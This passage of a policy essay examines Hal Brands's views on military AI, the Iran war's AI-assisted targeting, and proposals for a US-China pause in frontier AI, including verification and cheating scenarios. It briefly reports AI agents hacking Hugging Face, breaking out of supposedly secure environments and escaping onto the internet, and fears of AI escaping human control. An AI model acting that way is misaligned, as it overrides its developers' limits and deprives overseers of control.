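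Alnajar's review does not mention Brands discussing either proposal, but Brands's position conflicts with the sabotage theory, whose logic comes from the Cold War ideas he distrusts. He is closer to Mazarr than his line about "bedrock" suggests, since in September 2026 he accepted that a slowdown might make sense if China showed restraint too. Resilience would also suit a country that wants to lead but expects to be overtaken one day.

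### AI in the war on Iran

In August 2025 Brands wrote that AI was "already transforming how militaries fight." The war on Iran six months later was the largest test of that claim so far. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by mid-April. They used AI to combine intelligence from many sources, help rank targets, and assemble strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons assigned to a mission. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven, a targeting platform made by Palantir.

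The gain was mostly in speed. Work that once occupied rooms full of analysts now takes much less time, and Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. But a faster system also spreads bad information faster, and officers who approve hundreds of targets a day have little time to check each one. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, 2026) described press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

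Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed yet again in Iran, even with AI's help. Air forces have often destroyed their targets without making the enemy give in, as the United States did in North Vietnam, and using AI to help choose targets doesn't solve that problem.

The war with Iran is an imperfect guide to a war with China, which has far better air defenses, a large nuclear arsenal and capable AI of its own. But the United States had an enormous lead over Iran in military AI, and Iran still fought on and hit targets across the Gulf. If that lead could not force a much weaker country to give way, a smaller one is unlikely to intimidate China. The war also fits Schneider's warning about overconfidence.

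### More than killer drones

Brands's October column "The Pentagon Needs More Than Killer Drones" followed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's September 30 speech at Quantico, in which he announced the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The command is meant to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). It should begin work in late 2027.

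Like Brands, the retired general David Petraeus wanted more. Three days after Brands's column, Livingstone (2026) reported in *US military needs ‘urgent revolutionary institutional change’ to prepare for modern war* that Petraeus had praised the new command but thought the whole military must prepare quickly for autonomous war.

Two of Brands's AEI colleagues, John Ferrari and Dillon Prochnicki, had argued in a report that summer that buying drones is not enough. Small Wars Journal's *Killer Drones* (2026) summarizes their reasoning. Cheap drones can destroy expensive equipment, so an army has to spread its forces out. Scattered units then need a constant flow of data to fight together, and the enemy can attack that flow. An army that buys thousands of drones but neglects its communications is therefore still vulnerable, though in its data links rather than its massed equipment.

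Brands saw a similar weakness on a larger scale. The title of another column from that autumn, "Sea, Space, and Cyberspace Are All Under Siege," names three domains that American forces, including any drone unit in the western Pacific, depend on to move and communicate far from home.

The Pentagon also has to get its people to use what it buys. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Steckler (2026) identifies eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as a case study. He suggests that America's military edge may depend on how fast it builds and adopts AI. This applies Brands's argument about diffusion to the armed forces, and it raises a difficulty for his argument about stability. The American lead in models is a matter of months, but the Pentagon often takes years to field a new system, and by then China may have a model just as good.

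The military can adopt some kinds of AI quickly. Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the Pentagon's chatbot service, GenAI.mil, reached 1.5 million users in about six months. He wants officers to go beyond using AI and learn to command it. Drafting memos with a chatbot saves soldiers time but would do little to affect an enemy.

The Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that American war plans assume a technological superiority that may not last. If adversaries field autonomous systems faster, adapt sooner and make more munitions, American advantages will shrink as a war drags on. The paper recommends controlled battlefield experiments with allies, which resembles Brands's suggestion that the Pentagon learn about drones from Ukraine. It also notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy put homeland defense and the Western Hemisphere first,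 ahead of China, which had held the top place in 2022.

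## Can the United States slow AI down without losing its lead?

In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower development of frontier models. Brands responded within days in a column titled "The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China." According to AEI's summary of the column, he adds the condition that a United States considering a pause "also needs to get serious about ensuring reciprocal Chinese restraint."

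### Why AI companies asked to slow down

The campaign had started in July, when more than 1,100 employees of the leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics quickly accused the signers of being naive about China and of seeking rules that would protect their own companies. They also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the labs could stop themselves.

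Competition is much of the reason AI labs don't slow down. A lab that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to labs that don't, and competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Thorbecke (2026) observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Silicon Valley's leaders often name China as the reason they can't stop, although the strongest pressure since ChatGPT's release seems to have come from one another.

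Amodei made the case again in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier," and by September 12 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed calls to slow down. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) writes that they spoke up after several incidents in which AI agents did things their developers had not intended, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The larger fear was recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps build a better one until people can no longer control them.

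Parrack defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its top speed, for example by capping the computing power that labs use for it. Companies would keep selling and deploying their existing models. So far, people have mostly discussed the idea rather than acted on it. The Center for American Progress, a left-of-center think tank, noted that OpenAI's chief scientist had endorsed coordinated slowing but that the company had not formally paused anything.

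### Brands's condition

Brands had given such fears less weight in November 2025, when he told Pethokoukis that alarming scenarios should not paralyze policy because rivals would act regardless. The September column is more consistent with that remark than it first appears. If rivals act regardless, a country that slows down alone falls behind, so a slowdown makes sense only if Washington can change what China does.

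This condition also lets him avoid judging how dangerous AI is, which he has said he is not competent to do. If the company leaders are right, a Chinese system that escapes control could do as much harm as an American one, so an American pause alone would leave much of the danger in place. If they are wrong, Chinese restraint means that the United States has not needlessly given up its lead. But people who think the danger is both large and close will find the condition too strict, because they would rather have one of the two leading countries move carefully than neither.

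### What a pause would cost

The effect of an American pause on the U.S. lead depends on what China does. Suppose, in an example that is not Brands's own, that the United States leads by 12 months, both countries normally progress at the same speed, and American labs pause for six months. If China continues at full speed, the lead falls to six months. If China slows to half speed, the lead falls to nine. If China stops too, the lead stays at 12.

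The results look worse with current estimates of the lead. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the lead at six to nine months and said new Chinese models had not changed the company's view. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at only two to three months. The table applies the same six-month pause to each estimate.

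| American lead before the pause | China at full speed | China at half speed | China also stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (illustration) | 6 months ahead | 9 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
| 6–9 months (Stanford FSI) | level to 3 months ahead | 3–6 months ahead | 6–9 months ahead |
| 2–3 months (Asia Society) | 3–4 months behind | level to 1 month behind | 2–3 months ahead |

If the lowest estimate of the US lead is right, China would catch up or pull slightly ahead even working at half speed. The claim in Brands's title therefore holds only if the lead is longer or China shows real restraint.

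The arithmetic probably overstates how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models. They train on the models' answers and copy methods once someone has shown that they work. If American labs stopped advancing, Chinese labs would soon run out of things to copy and have to make their own discoveries, which takes longer. The Substack essay *America First* asks whether the United States could pace AI alone. Its subtitle says that only one country can produce a frontier model, and coordination with China is necessary only if China could otherwise overtake the United States.

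But if AI begins to do most AI research, progress could speed up so much that a six-month delay would set the United States back far more than it would today. The companies want a slowdown because this could happen, but it is also the situation in which a one-sided slowdown would do the most harm to the American lead.

Parrack thinks people should measure the American lead in computing power rather than in models. The lead in models is a few months, but by his estimate the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, an advantage that would take years to close. If Chinese models caught up during an American pause, American companies could still run many more copies of an equally good model, which would let the country use AI in more offices, laboratories and military units. This argument should appeal to Brands, who puts great weight on diffusion. It also strengthens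 his case against selling chips to China, because each large shipment reduces the advantage that would let the United States pause without losing its lead.

### How would anyone check?

Reciprocal restraint requires each government to check whether the other is keeping its promise. This is partly feasible because a large training run needs many advanced chips and a lot of electricity. Satellites can spot big data centers, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing.

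In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed a way for inspectors to check how a model was trained. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model during training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole run, and they would repeat small parts of it to check whether the recorded training produced those snapshots. Inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory onward, because a developer could otherwise evade the checks by using unregistered chips in a secret data center.

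The kind of pacing Parrack describes would harm the economy less than other slowdowns, but it would be harder to check than a complete stop and may be the easiest to cheat on. It limits research but lets companies keep serving customers, often with the same chips and buildings they use for research. Inspectors would need to know whether a million copies of a model were answering customers' questions or running experiments to build its successor.

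Inspections also reveal secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that governments often reject arms control agreements they would otherwise want because inspections good enough to catch cheating would also expose their weaknesses. Chinese inspectors in an American data center might learn how to build better models or where to aim a cyberattack.

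Arms control had mixed results during the Cold War. The superpowers signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 with no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest germ-weapons program in history. Their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles placed American inspectors outside a factory in Votkinsk and Soviet ones outside a plant in Utah, and it led to the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. Limits on AI would be harder to verify, because improvements to an algorithm are much harder to count than missiles.

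### What would make China agree?

Beijing has an obvious reason to refuse a mutual halt, which would preserve the American lead. That is the best outcome for Washington, but it asks China to accept second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, says China will not agree to a deal that leaves it there permanently. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal.

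Brands is likely to welcome this kind of pressure. In his August 2025 column, he doubted that the United States could win while "voluntarily giving up some of its most important weapons," meaning export controls. Washington could also use these controls as leverage, tightening them if China refused to slow down and relaxing them if it agreed.

The leverage has limits. Asia Society points out that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months while Washington was tightening its controls. This suggests that China can withstand a good deal of pressure, although its models might have improved even faster without the controls. China can also retaliate by withholding rare earths.

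A deal could instead set a ceiling that neither country may pass. China would have more reason to accept, since its labs could keep working until they reached the same level as American ones. But the American lead in models would then disappear, and Brands considers American advantage the basis of stability. He must either accept near-parity at the frontier, perhaps with a lead in computing power to compensate, or find enough pressure to make China accept a lasting disadvantage, which seems considerably harder.

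### What happens if China cheats?

The penalty for cheating has to come before the cheater gains much. Suppose China broke a mutual pause, American intelligence took four months to notice, and American labs then needed two months to return to full speed. China would have gained six months. With a 12-month lead, the United States would still be ahead, but with a three-month lead, it would already be behind when it responded.

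The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear testing. It and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 Moscow suddenly resumed with a long series of tests, including the largest explosion ever set off, and Washington was not ready to respond on the same scale. In June 1963 President Kennedy tried again, promising that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. That August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty, which lasted partly because nobody could hide an atmospheric test.

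An AI agreement would need similar preparation. American labs could keep staff and computing power ready to resume work, and allies could agree in advance to cut off chips and chip-making equipment. But being ready to restart quickly makes a pause look less sincere, and Chinese leaders might see it as a plan to break the deal first.

### A gift to China, or a way off the track?

Some critics think the United States shouldn't try to slow AI down at all. Marc Thiessen, Brands's colleague at AEI, argues that any slowdown would give China the advantage. Leavy (2026) largely agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and praises President Trump's instincts after Trump stressed winning in a burst of posts. The table supports these critics if China continues at full speed and the lead in models is what matters. Their case is weaker if losing control of AI is the greater danger,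 because a country gains little from being first to build something it cannot control.

Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, comes close to the opposite view. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) blames the drive to build AI as fast as possible and wants the United States and China to make safety a shared priority. He cites reports of AI agents breaking out of supposedly secure environments and hacking into companies. He also cites the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Hyams sits on the board of a super PAC that supports limits on AI.

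Bauschard adds that Amodei's position is contradictory. Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead because advanced AI would be decisive, but he also warns that such AI might escape human control. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control a technology that powerful. Brands faces a milder version of this question, since he too wants both a lead and, on the right terms, a slowdown. He can answer that a lead gives the United States time to be careful.

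Brands is between the two camps, though his condition puts him closer to Thiessen in practice. Both would have the United States keep going if China refuses to slow down or nobody can verify that it has. Unlike Thiessen, Brands thinks the bargain is worth seeking.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment favors limited cooperation that does not depend on trust. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Anton Leicht and Singer (2026) say that AI is moving faster than most institutions can follow, and they doubt that governments are keeping up. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, believe that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but have plenty to discuss. Governments could warn each other when an AI agent escapes onto the internet, or compare ways to stop terrorists from using models to make biological weapons. Each would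 benefit even if it distrusted the other completely. But these measures wouldn't slow frontier research, and they avoid the problem of verification largely because they require less of each country.

### The "AI danger zone"

On November 16 Brands returned to the subject with "How the US Can Survive the AI Danger Zone." In the 2022 book, "danger zone" meant the decade when a China past its peak might gamble on war.

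AI could create a different danger zone. It might be the years when AI makes computer networks or power grids easier to attack and defenses can't improve fast enough to keep up. A slowdown would help then, because companies and governments could repair weaknesses before stronger models arrived. The danger zone might also be a period in which China is close behind and tempted to act before the United States pulls away. A slowdown could then make things worse by keeping the race close for longer, unless it also reassured Beijing that no decisive American breakthrough was coming.

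### Trump, Xi and the autumn meetings

The two governments had discussed AI before. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both could easily agree to this because neither wanted to hand that decision to AI.

Trump and Xi planned to meet at the White House in late September 2026 with the leaders of the largest AI companies. Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress urged them to discuss pacing AI development at the meeting, because important groups might not take the idea seriously until at least one government did.

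No pacing agreement seems to have followed. On October 6 Salib was still explaining how Washington might get one, and at the end of the month Parrack was asking whether the United States could risk slowing down at all.

Brands was scornful of the leaders' November summit in Shenzhen. AEI's summary of his column calls the summit "ridiculous" and tells readers not to be fooled by it. But the proxy wars he pointed to need not rule out a bargain on AI. In 1972, Richard Nixon signed missile treaties in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbors, while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam.
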